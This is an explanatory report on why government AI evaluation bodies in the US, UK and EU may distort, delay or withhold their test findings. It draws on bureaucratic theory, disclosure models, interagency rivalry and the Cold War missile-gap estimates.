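# How Government AI Testing Bodies Come to Distort, Delay or Withhold Their Findings

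## The government bodies that test AI and the path of a finding

A government can test an AI model carefully, learn that it helps an amateur break into a hospital's computers, and still leave the public or its own ministers believing that it does not. This can happen because several of the people who handle a result before it reaches its readers stand to gain or lose from it.

Since late 2023, a number of governments have set up units to examine the most capable AI models, often before companies release them. In this report, an evaluation body is a government unit that tests what AI systems can do and how they can fail. A finding is a test result together with the body's judgement of what the result means. For example, a body might report that a model solved 26 of 40 tasks and judge that it could give real help to an inexperienced attacker. Most readers could not interpret the number without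 that judgement.

The American body has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* recounts, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had "Safety" in its name until February 2025. The European Union's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, and defence and intelligence agencies also take part in testing. Their positions in late 2026 were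 roughly these:

| Body | Sponsoring department | Budget | Staff | Legal powers over developers | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department, through NIST | $10m a year; about $15m in 2026 with one-off money | Under a third of UK AISI's | None; voluntary agreements | None in its mandate |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Roughly $80m to $90m a year, before new money in October 2026 | More than three times CAISSI's | No direct regulatory powers | None in law |
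| EU AI Office | European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | About 140 planned in 2024 | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can fine developers | No general duty to publish test results |
| Security agencies (US defence and intelligence agencies, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre) | Defence, intelligence or foreign ministries | Mostly secret | Mostly secret | Those of general security law | None; much of the work is secret |

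Press accounts of the American center's annual budget differ because one includes temporary funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10m, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15m. The $10m is the most that Congress provides. The explanatory statement to the 2026 spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside at least $55m for NIST's AI work, of which "up to" $10m is for the center. Transformer adds $5m a year from a $10m award that the center is spreading over two years. The award, which MeriTalk reported in 2024, came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Transformer calls it a loan, while Representative Haley Stevens, writing to FedScoop, called it a one-time grant. Either way the money does not recur, so $10m is the better guide to what the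 center can plan on.

The same difference explains a second apparent conflict. Associated Press puts the American unit's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American. Eight times $10m is $80m, and six times $15m is $90m, so both imply a similar British budget. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI a further £120m. Neither AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* nor the trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says what period that sum covers, so it cannot yet be treated as a yearly figure. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the same Budget put £40m into a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

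CAISSI's weak legal standing probably matters more than its funding. It has no statute of its own and works under directions from the Commerce Secretary. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 to write the office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but a committee vote is an early step. For now, Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISSI. Associated Press describes it as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but that is hard to reconcile with its place inside NIST, whose head is also CAISSI's acting director.

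Nothing obliges CAISSI to publish its findings. Its official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers evaluations, voluntary standards and joint work with defence and intelligence agencies, but does not mention publication. In car safety, by contrast, federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe standards based on it, as the Associated Press notes.

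The mandate also makes CAISI industry's main point of contact in government and requires it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISI therefore has a dual mandate, to promote an industry and to judge its safety. Britain has a milder version. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents spending on AI security partly as a way to give investors confidence and speed up adoption.

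### From choosing a model to releasing a report

A finding starts when somebody picks a model to test. CAISI's mandate steers it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and towards the systems of rival countries. A danger outside those fields may never produce a finding, even if nobody suppresses anything. The unit's managers choose what to test within the mandate, which the Commerce Secretary can rewrite. The unit is also small for its workload, which narrows the choice further. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* counts seventeen tasks assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan alone.

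Next, the testers need access to the model. They need no permission to test an open-weight model, which its developer posts for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed an assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Only the developer can give testers access to a closed model. In the United States and Britain the developer may refuse, so it can also bargain over which version the testers see and for how long. In the EU, the AI Office can compel access under the AI Act. American testers are therefore freest to examine, and to write about, open models from abroad, though this is an inference from the access arrangements.

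The terms of access can determine the result before anyone runs a test. Companies fit their models with safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. Testing with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get out of the model, while testing with them off measures what it could do for someone who gets around them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 2026, says that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. That wording leaves room for exceptions, and a developer that supplies only the safeguarded version will tend to get a more reassuring score. Officials can also change the terms. The same announcement says earlier agreements were renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

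Then the testers design and run the tests, deciding on the tasks, the software tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. A model that fails to break into a system on its first try may succeed on its tenth, so a team short of time or computing power can give it too low a score without meaning to. Specialists from other agencies may join in, sometimes in classified settings, through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. They bring knowledge of real threats that a civilian laboratory lacks, along with their own agencies' priorities.

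Testers still have to interpret a raw score. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the testing of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked whether it had booked the right flight, but a tester who checks only that can miss a huge mistake along the way. So someone has to decide how much of the record to read, whether a suspicious success counts, and which other models make a fair comparison. The scientists have the most control at this stage, though their managers can overrule them.

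Drafters decide where each part of a finding appears, and so who reads it. NIST lists reports, briefings and memos among the unit's products, and the same evaluation can be used in all of them. A public report may also have a classified annex that only readers with security clearance can see. Lawyers check for legal problems, and a developer may ask the drafters to remove trade secrets. A caveat moved from the first page to an appendix is still in the report, but far fewer people will see it.

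The draft then goes for clearance, the approval that a report needs from officials above or outside the testing body before release. CAISI's drafts go up through NIST and the Commerce Department, and lately towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information in October 2026, says that two White House officials already co-manage the unit and that three of its senior people are due to report to them. An official who clears a report need not understand the tests, and can ask for softer wording, send the draft back for another review or not answer. Officials can also halt all releases at once. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments. There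 was at least one exception, the GLM-5.2 report of July.

After clearance, the body publishes the finding, shares it privately or shelves it. Some findings reach the public indirectly, in the safety documents that companies issue with their models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The British team may have found more, or the difference may reflect what each company chose to publish or what each government allowed it to publish. It isn't clear from the documents alone which explanation is right.

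### Distortion, delay and withholding

An invented example helps distinguish the failures. Suppose a company wants to sell a model called Heron to hospitals, and a testing body gives it 40 hacking tasks. Heron solves 9 with one attempt at each task and 26 with ten attempts at each. The testers judge that a patient amateur could use Heron to get into a hospital network.

Distortion is a change to a finding, or to the test behind it, that makes the finding misleading. If a manager cuts the ten-attempt result, and the published report gives only the 9 and concludes that Heron "rarely succeeds", the report misleads readers even though every number in it is true. The definition does not depend on motive. If the manager had instead cut the ten-attempt test beforehand to save money, and the report did not mention this limit, readers would be misled just as badly.

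Delay means holding a finished finding until it matters less to a decision. The testers finish in March, the health ministry signs its contract for Heron in May, and the sponsoring department clears the report, unchanged, in June. Time the testers spend checking their work is not delay, because the finding isn't finished until they have checked it. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart, because they usually see only the publication date.

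Withholding means keeping a finding from people who would otherwise receive it, whether the public, the legislature or other agencies. Suppose the body normally sends such results to the agency that defends hospital networks, but this time the department keeps the report to itself. That agency then does not learn what the minister knows about Heron.

Withholding can be the right thing to do. If the department strikes out the exact steps by which Heron got in, it protects the hospitals. If it strikes out the 26, it protects itself, or Heron's maker. Both cuts may carry the same stamp, "security". It helps to ask what an attacker could do with the missing passage: quite a lot with the steps, very little with a count of successes. (There are harder cases. The bare news that a certain kind of attack works can be a useful hint to someone who was about to give up on it.)

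A private warning is different, because somebody who can act learns of the danger sooner and nobody has yet been denied a report they were due. If the testers telephone Heron's maker on the day they see the result, the maker can repair the model, whereas publishing at once would tell attackers about the weakness while the hospitals still had no defence. Software security has worked this way for years. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor, allows a fixed period for a repair, commonly 90 days, and then publishes. The American testing agreements have a similar private channel, and NIST counts "voluntary product improvements" among their purposes. Warning a minister is also justified, because a minister can stop a purchase or alert the hospitals, and may need details that the public does not.

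That defence weakens with time. Once the maker has repaired Heron, most of the reason for secrecy is gone, and any hospital that ran the old version has good reason to want to know. If the maker decides against a repair, as it may under a voluntary agreement, the hospitals need the warning more, because nobody else will protect them. A minister who hears of the danger and tells no one leaves them in the same position. In practice, a private warning differs from withholding in that someone has set a date or an event after which the other readers get the finding too. Without one, a warning can turn into withholding even if nobody decides to withhold.

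## Why a testing body may gain by not reporting what it found

Some findings are withheld through neglect. In other cases, the officials who handle a finding would be worse off if it came out, even if they are not corrupt. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about what officials want, and their best-known answers are a bigger budget, survival and territory, autonomy, and a good reputation. A finding that is harmless to an official with one of these motives can do serious harm to an official with another. Harmful findings in this sense include some that make AI look very dangerous and some that make it look safe.

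### Four accounts of what officials want

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, the economist William Niskanen (1968) assumed that officials make their bureau's total budget as large as they can. He listed salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage and the ease of running and changing the bureau as things officials may want, and claimed that all of these rise with the budget. The budget would then be a fair proxy for what officials want, even those who mostly want to do good. He also assumed that a bureau doesn't sell by the unit, as a shop does, but offers its sponsor a whole programme of work for one lump sum, take it or leave it. The bureau can therefore extract everything the work is worth to the sponsor. In his numerical example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units, and a bureau facing the same costs and demand would produce 167.

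On this account, a testing unit's managers lose by reporting anything that suggests its work is unnecessary or could be done for less money. Suppose they learn that an automated check catches the same flaws as a month of expert work, or that two years of tests for some danger have turned up nothing. Either result is an argument for a smaller grant. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time promoting the public "need" for their work, and he saw no incentive for a well-funded bureau to learn or reveal its minimum costs. Stockfisch (1976) went further in *Analysis of Bureaucratic Behavior*, arguing that because outsiders can use knowledge of how a bureau works to cut its budget, the bureau puts part of its effort into avoiding information that its formal goal requires.

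The main objection to Niskanen's model is that it treats the sponsor as almost entirely passive. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) recounts that his 1971 book, which Miller and Moe judged the most influential case for blaming bureaucracy for overextended government, began with passive sponsors and only later let them pursue their own interests. Real legislatures can demand cost figures, send in auditors and cut the grant. CAISI, with a ceiling on its budget and a mandate that the Commerce Secretary can rewrite, is in no position to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Its managers have more reason to consider what the sponsor would like to hear. If the sponsor wants the AI industry to grow, an alarming finding puts the budget at risk, which reverses the prediction that officials will exaggerate danger.

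So the budget motive can distort a finding in either direction, depending on who pays. Niskanen suggested ways to test his theory, such as comparing public with private hospitals, but his 1968 paper reported no such comparison. A RAND report on defence gives some support for the general link between budgets and distortion. It tied distorted information to perverse incentives in the budget process and proposed giving the military departments more freedom over how they spend.

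Anthony Downs, another economist, gives officials a longer list of motives in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). They want power, income, prestige, security and convenience, but they also feel loyalty, take pride in good work and wish to serve the public. "Climbers" seek promotion, "conservers" try to keep what they have, and others devote themselves to a policy, an organisation or the nation. Downs argued that all of these officials distort the information they pass up to their superiors, and that in many common situations the distortions accumulate from level to level. Those at the top of a tall hierarchy then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. If each of five levels drops a tenth of the bad news it receives, for example, only about 59% reaches the top. Breton similarly argues that officials withhold or alter information on its way up so that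 their superiors will think well of them.

Downs also thought that senior officials fear thorough investigations by outsiders because they know that much of what their subordinates do makes little sense given the organisation's stated goals. For a testing unit, the dangerous finding might be that it cleared a model last year using a faulty test. Reporting a finding can also start a dispute with another department. Each bureau defends a policy area with unclear borders, and some avoid fights by keeping their work too narrow. A unit that finds an AI model giving useful help with weapons has entered another department's area, and the more serious the help, the harder it will be for that department to ignore.

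Downs presented all this as hypotheses condensed from a book, without the evidence. The hypotheses also fit some bodies better than others, because his definition of a bureau requires that its highest-ranking members personally know fewer than half of the other members. A small testing unit hardly meets that condition, but the Commerce Department, which CAISI's drafts have to pass through, certainly does.

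The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that one motive could explain so many different agencies. He used case studies of regulators to attack theories that reduce their behaviour to rational budget-maximizing, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012). He put more weight on autonomy, meaning that an agency has a task that is clearly its own, few rivals, and few outsiders with a say in how it does the work. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, also preferred autonomy to "bureaucratic power" as an explanation. An agency head who values autonomy may turn down money if it comes with a controversial new task.

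The findings that threaten a testing body's autonomy are mostly the very alarming ones. Testers can handle a moderate weakness by sending the developer a memo. If they find that a model could help somebody shut down a power grid, the White House, the intelligence agencies and several committees of Congress will all want a say. The unit may then lose control of both the report's wording and the next test, even if the finding also brings it a larger budget. The theory's weakness is that it is hard to refute, because scholars have not agreed on how to define or measure autonomy (Caughey et al., 2019).

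Reputation is the broadest of the four motives. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a drug off the American market. He argued that its power rests largely on a reputation that inspires both praise and fear. The public sees it as a protector of patients, while drug companies see it more as a police officer. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the finished book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the agency's many audiences, including courts, Congress, the media, the regulated industry and the public. They judge its moral standing and whether it gets things right, has the technical skill to do so, and follows proper procedure.

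A finding is harder to publish when it raises a testing body's standing with one audience but lowers it with another. A warning about Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, would impress people who defend hospital networks and annoy a minister who wants hospitals to buy AI. Retractions and false alarms damage a body's standing with nearly everybody, which gives managers a reason to withhold a frightening but uncertain result. But keeping quiet about a known danger can ruin the body's reputation as a protector, so concern for reputation doesn't always favour silence.

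Some direct evidence on this motive comes from *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* (Maor, Gilad and Bloom, 2013), which analysed how Israel's banking regulator responded to public criticism and comment between 1998 and mid-2009. The regulator tended to stay silent on matters where its reputation was strong and on matters outside its distinct jurisdiction. The study covers only one regulator, and deciding whether to answer opinions is quite different from deciding whether to release a test result. Still, it suggests that silence can follow a pattern that an outsider could measure.

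### The dual mandate

These motives conflict most sharply when the same officials must promote an industry and judge its safety. If testers find that Heron can help an amateur get into a hospital network, they have done their job well, but they have also made it harder for their colleagues to persuade hospitals to use AI. If the two groups worked in separate agencies, they would have to argue in front of a minister or in public. When they share an agency, its head can settle the disagreement before anyone outside hears of it.

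The head is unlikely to weigh the two jobs evenly, partly because promotion produces results that people can count, such as investments and contracts, and attacks prevented by a warning are hard to count. Another reason is that the developer will complain immediately, while the harm from keeping quiet may come years later under a different head, or never. This can affect a finding without anyone ordering a false report. A manager may ask for one more check, or prefer "limited uplift" to "real help". The usual historical example of a body with both jobs is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

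There are also arguments against separating promotion from safety testing. People who promote an industry have good reason to fear a disaster that would turn the public against it. Companies may also give a friendly agency access that they would refuse to an inspector, which matters a lot where access is voluntary. And a pure safety agency would have its own bias, since by Niskanen's reasoning it would gain from finding more danger. Separating the two jobs therefore changes which findings would hurt an agency, but the agency would still have something to gain or lose from what it finds.

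CAISI's mandate also directs its attention to the systems of rival countries. An alarming result about a Chinese model may serve both of its jobs, safety and helping American companies, but the same result about an American model puts them in conflict. The mandate alone doesn't show which job had more influence on a finding, but it gives readers reason to ask whether CAISI applied the same tests and language to both countries' models.

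### Why silence should give a body away

Keeping quiet may still harm a testing body, because its audience can ask why it has said nothing. In the result economists call unraveling, an audience reads silence as bad news, so everyone with a finding ends up disclosing it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses university grades to show why almost everyone ends up disclosing. Suppose students' averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only those with 3.8 or more tell employers. An employer who hears nothing will guess 2.9, the average of the students who kept quiet. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by speaking up. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 speak up too. This continues until only the very worst student has nothing to gain, because the best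 of the silent students are always above the silent group's average.

The argument is encouraging for a testing body whose managers want to reassure the public, because they would publish a mildly worrying finding to stop people from assuming something worse. But it depends on three conditions. The audience must be able to check the claim, disclosure must have no drawbacks for the testing body, and the audience must know that a finding exists. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, add that both sides must interpret the information in the same way. Each of these conditions can fail in government AI testing. For example, outsiders can rerun a test on an open-weight model, but rarely on a closed model with its safeguards off, and a developer may stop cooperating with the testers if they publish.

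Even a small cost stops the process early, as Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed. If findings are spread evenly on a scale from 0, very alarming, to 1, very reassuring, and publication costs the body the equivalent of 0.1 on that scale, it will withhold everything below 0.2. The audience treats silence as a finding of 0.1, the average of the withheld findings. Publishing a finding of 0.2 is also worth 0.1 after the cost, so at that point the managers are indifferent. In this example the share withheld is twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 they publish nothing.

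*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies the same idea to the age of an observation. It finds that if certifying the age costs anything, holders of fresh observations certify it and holders of stale ones stay quiet. A testing body whose only results concern last year's version of a model might do the same.

### When outsiders don't know whether a finding exists

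In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that the audience knows a finding exists. He wanted to explain why company managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing future earnings. His answer was that investors can't be sure a manager has any news. Some managers are silent because they have none and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them.

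A testing body can do the same. Let q be the chance that it holds a finding on some model. If it does, the finding is equally likely to have any value from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring). The managers want to look as reassuring as possible. They can publish the finding truthfully or say nothing, but they can't prove that they have nothing to publish.

Call the audience's reading of silence c. Managers with a finding above c do better by publishing it, and those with a finding below c do better by keeping quiet, so c is also the cut-off. To work out c, look at who is silent. A share 1−q of all cases involves no finding. The audience's best guess there is the overall average, ½. Another share, q × c, involves a finding that the managers are hiding. These findings lie evenly between 0 and c, so they average c/2. The reading of silence is the average over both groups:

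c = [(1−q) × ½ + qc × c/2] / [(1−q) + qc]

Multiply both sides by the bottom of the fraction, double everything and collect the terms:

qc² + 2(1−q)c − (1−q) = 0

This is an ordinary quadratic equation in c, and its positive solution is

c = (√(1−q) − (1−q)) / q

For example, q = 0.5 gives c = 0.414. Out of 1,000 cases, 500 involve no finding and have an average value of 0.5, and the other 500 involve a finding. The managers hide 41.4% of the findings, or about 207, with an average value of 0.207. The 500 cases without a finding and the 207 hidden ones together average 0.414, which equals c, so the audience's guess is correct on average and nobody has a reason to change what they do. Smith derives the condition for any spread of values and proves that there is only one such cut-off and that it is always below the overall average.

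| Chance that the body holds a finding (q) | Share of its findings that it withholds | Chance that a silence hides a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |

A testing body can hide less when outsiders know that a test took place. Managers with a finding worth 0.3 will withhold it if outsiders think there is an even chance that no finding exists. They will publish it if outsiders are 90% sure that one does, because outsiders would then rate silence below 0.3. This is the main theoretical case for public registers of tests. Even slight doubt still helps the body, though. If outsiders are 99% sure that a finding exists, the body can still hide 9% of what it finds, and they would have to be 99.99% sure to bring that down to 1%.

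A body that tests more models without saying which ones hides a smaller share of its findings, but at first not a smaller number. The chance that a finding both exists and stays hidden is q × c, which is 21% when q is 0.5, 25% when it is 0.75 and 22% when it is 0.9. It also matters who announces a test, and when. If managers can wait for the result before deciding whether to mention the test, they will mention the tests that went well, and outsiders will again doubt whether the others took place, which lets the managers hide those results.

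A testing body with nothing to report could help reduce withholding by proving that it has nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies a version of Dye's model in which uninformed managers can distinguish themselves from those who are hiding something, and finds more disclosure than in the original. In one case, strategic withholding disappears. The equivalent for a testing body might be a dated notice, with evidence, that the developer withdrew access before the tests began. Saying only that the results were "inconclusive" wouldn't be enough, because a body with an alarming result could say the same.

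### Superiors, inattentive audiences and bodies that gain from alarm

In Dye's model, the person who decides whether to publish has no superior. In a government, a superior may punish disclosure, so the official weighs public suspicion against the risk to their career. A fixed penalty for publishing works like the disclosure cost described above. If the penalty is worth 0.1 on the scale and q is 0.99, the share of findings withheld rises from 9% to about 23%. Real penalties probably fall most heavily on the most alarming findings, which managers already want to hide. If the penalty for those is large enough, the official may still withhold a finding when the audience knows for certain that it exists and assumes the worst.

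The model also works only if the audience notices silence and draws the right conclusion from it. Many people won't know that a test was due. If everybody takes silence to mean nothing in particular, they read it as 0.5, and the managers can hide the worse half of their findings. If half the audience is that trusting and the other half is suspicious, managers who care about average opinion will hide the worst third, even though a finding certainly exists. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that even small errors in how an audience processes information can greatly change the predictions.

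Evidence from company reporting suggests that the model predicts too much hiding. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma showing that voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often they do so. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. A testing body's scientists may also want that reputation, though the threat of a lawsuit is probably weaker where no law requires publication.

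Finally, some bodies gain from alarm. A unit seeking a larger grant, or testing a rival country's model, may prefer frightening results. If outsiders know this, the example is reversed: the managers withhold the most reassuring findings, and outsiders should read silence as a sign that the danger is smaller than they had thought. But if outsiders don't know which way the managers lean, and think a wish to reassure and a wish to alarm equally likely, silence could hide either kind of finding, so their best guess stays at 0.5. Managers who want to reassure then hide everything below 0.5, and those who want to alarm hide everything above it. This is true however sure outsiders are that a test took place, because raising q doesn't reveal the motive. A register of tests would therefore do less to discipline a body with an unclear or changing mandate than the figures in the table suggest.

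### Judgements that nobody can check

All of these examples assume that a published finding is true. That is reasonable for a score, such as 26 tasks out of 40, if somebody else can rerun the tests. It is less reasonable for the judgement that comes with the score, such as that a model gives "real help" to an amateur. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the audience can't verify. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) places their work among the founding studies of verifiability.

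How much of a report an audience can believe depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose the testers want the public's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. They can't credibly report an exact value, because everybody would expect them to add a little. At most, they can credibly say whether the finding is below or above 0.3, and the public then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. Testers whose finding is exactly 0.3 want an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they have no reason to prefer either message. If the gap in interests grows to 0.25 or more, no message carries any information. The same is true if testers always want to look as reassuring as possible, like those in Dye's example.

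Readers can often judge an alarming finding about AI by its evidence alone, but their confidence in a reassuring one depends more on how far they trust the testers. A complete record of a model breaking into a test network can prove that the model is able to do so, but a record of failed attempts cannot prove that it is unable to, because another team might succeed with better tools or more tries.

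## When rivalry between agencies corrects findings and when it distorts them

That other team may work for the same government. If a civilian testing body reports that Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, can't help an amateur break into a hospital network, a defence agency with its own testers can try harder and reach a different answer. Agencies compete for money, authority, staff and leaders' attention, so each has some reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. But the same competition can reward them for exaggerating, keeping data to themselves, or trading away a finding for something they want more.

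### Why rivals might bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when competition between interested parties brings out everything a decision maker needs to know, assuming that the decision maker can check whatever the parties report. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is shrewd, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want, because the decision maker can then infer from even a single party's silence that it is hiding something. If the decision maker is naive or badly informed, competition generally isn't enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

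Rivalry between agencies helps correct findings when the agencies want opposite answers. Suppose a trusting minister assumes that a model scores 0.5 on the earlier scale, halfway between very alarming and very reassuring, until somebody proves otherwise. Two agencies know the true score. One wants the minister's estimate to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible. If the score is 0.3, the agency that wants a low estimate publishes it, and if it is 0.7, the other one does. The minister doesn't need to work out what silence means, because one of the two always gains by correcting a mistake. But if both agencies want a high estimate, neither tells the minister about a score of 0.3. Two agencies can fight bitterly over staff and budgets and still want the same answer, perhaps because the same president appointed both heads.

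Opposed interests may also make people search harder. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single neutral investigator with two advocates, one for each side. It assumes that an investigator's reward depends on the decision that follows, not on how much evidence they find. A neutral investigator who has found good evidence for selling Heron to hospitals then has little reason to look for evidence against the sale, because the two would cancel out and leave the decision where it started. Two advocates don't have this problem, since each gains if their own side wins. But each will also hide evidence that hurts their side, so the arrangement works only if the opponent can find it.

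The more recent *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models several parties that start with no private knowledge and publicly choose which tests to run. Each party sees its results in private, then decides what to report to an audience that can verify the report. In this model, more competition tends to bring out more information, provided every party can run any test it likes, including one that overlaps with a rival's. Agencies that test closed AI models rarely have that freedom, because the developer controls access.

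Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that competition brings out more information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, and found that the two revealed more in total. However, the subjects did not have to please a minister or get a report cleared.

### What one clearance office does to two agencies

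Suppose two agencies have each found that Heron is dangerous, and that each withholds bad news 40% of the time. If they decide independently, both stay silent in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of cases. If a single office makes one decision for both reports and withholds bad news at the same rate, both agencies stay silent in 40% of cases, as if the second agency didn't exist.

Many real arrangements fall between these two. If a shared superior decides for both agencies in half of the cases and they decide independently in the rest, the danger stays hidden in 28% of all cases. A joint report can be worse than having one agency. If the two must agree on a single text, the report comes out only if both are willing, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of cases.

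| Arrangement | Cases in which the danger stays hidden |
|---|---|
| One agency | 40% |
| Two agencies that decide independently | 16% |
| Two agencies with a shared superior deciding half of the cases | 28% |
| Two agencies with one office clearing both reports | 40% |
| Two agencies with one joint report that either can block | 64% |

The example slightly overstates the benefit of independence, because it includes only real dangers. If each agency also raises a false alarm about one in ten harmless models, a minister with two independent agencies will hear at least one false alarm about 19% of harmless models. The minister then needs a way to tell real warnings from false ones, and may get used to ignoring both.

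### Leaving the checking to somebody else

A second agency may also lead the first to put in less effort. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled how a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs. They help less if even one agency already wants roughly what the leader wants, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each relies on the others. Ting also found that a leader who can abolish an agency's role may not need a duplicate.

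A simpler game (not Ting's own) shows how this can happen. Suppose a test is faulty, each agency gains 10 if anyone catches the fault, and any agency that checks loses 5 in effort. A lone agency would always check. Two agencies that can't agree whose job it is may each end up checking half of the time, because when the other does so, checking and waiting are both worth 5 on average. Nobody then checks in a quarter of cases. With three agencies, that share rises to about 35%.

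Competition can also stop agencies from helping each other. If the budget goes to whichever agency spots a danger first, an agency with revealing test records has a reason to withhold them. Its rivals then can't use the records to find other dangers or check whether the agency has understood them properly. Giving every agency the same records solves that problem, but they may all misread the records in the same way.

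### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American intelligence agencies made that kind of mistake about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and within weeks it launched the first satellites. American politicians began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

The agencies made their largest overestimate before they began to quarrel. In December 1957 they jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Howard Stoertz, who wrote the paper and had been a CIA estimator, also recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the wide differences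 between the agencies didn't emerge at the start.

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate, since published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, described three possible Soviet programmes and recorded which one each agency thought most likely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the corresponding figures for mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares the agencies' forecasts with analysts' later count of the launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

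| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual number, counted later | 4 | 91 |

The Air Force had the most obvious interest in a high estimate. It operated the American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of both. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site, accuses the armed services of exploiting the scare to raise the Pentagon's budget and names General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, as the worst offender. Walsh's forecasts don't prove this, since a sincere pessimist might have made them too. His stated reason, as Parkinson and Potter recount, was that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and would not be satisfied with a deterrent, though he accepted that it was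 not running a crash programme.

Budget interest explains the other services' estimates less well. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them a reason to play down the threat that justified its missiles. But the Navy was developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could hide at sea, and a Soviet force able to destroy bomber bases would have strengthened the case for it. The Army was working on a defence against incoming missiles, which a larger Soviet force would also have helped justify. Both still chose the low figure. The CIA had no missile programme to promote, yet its estimate for mid-1961 was more than 37 times too high.

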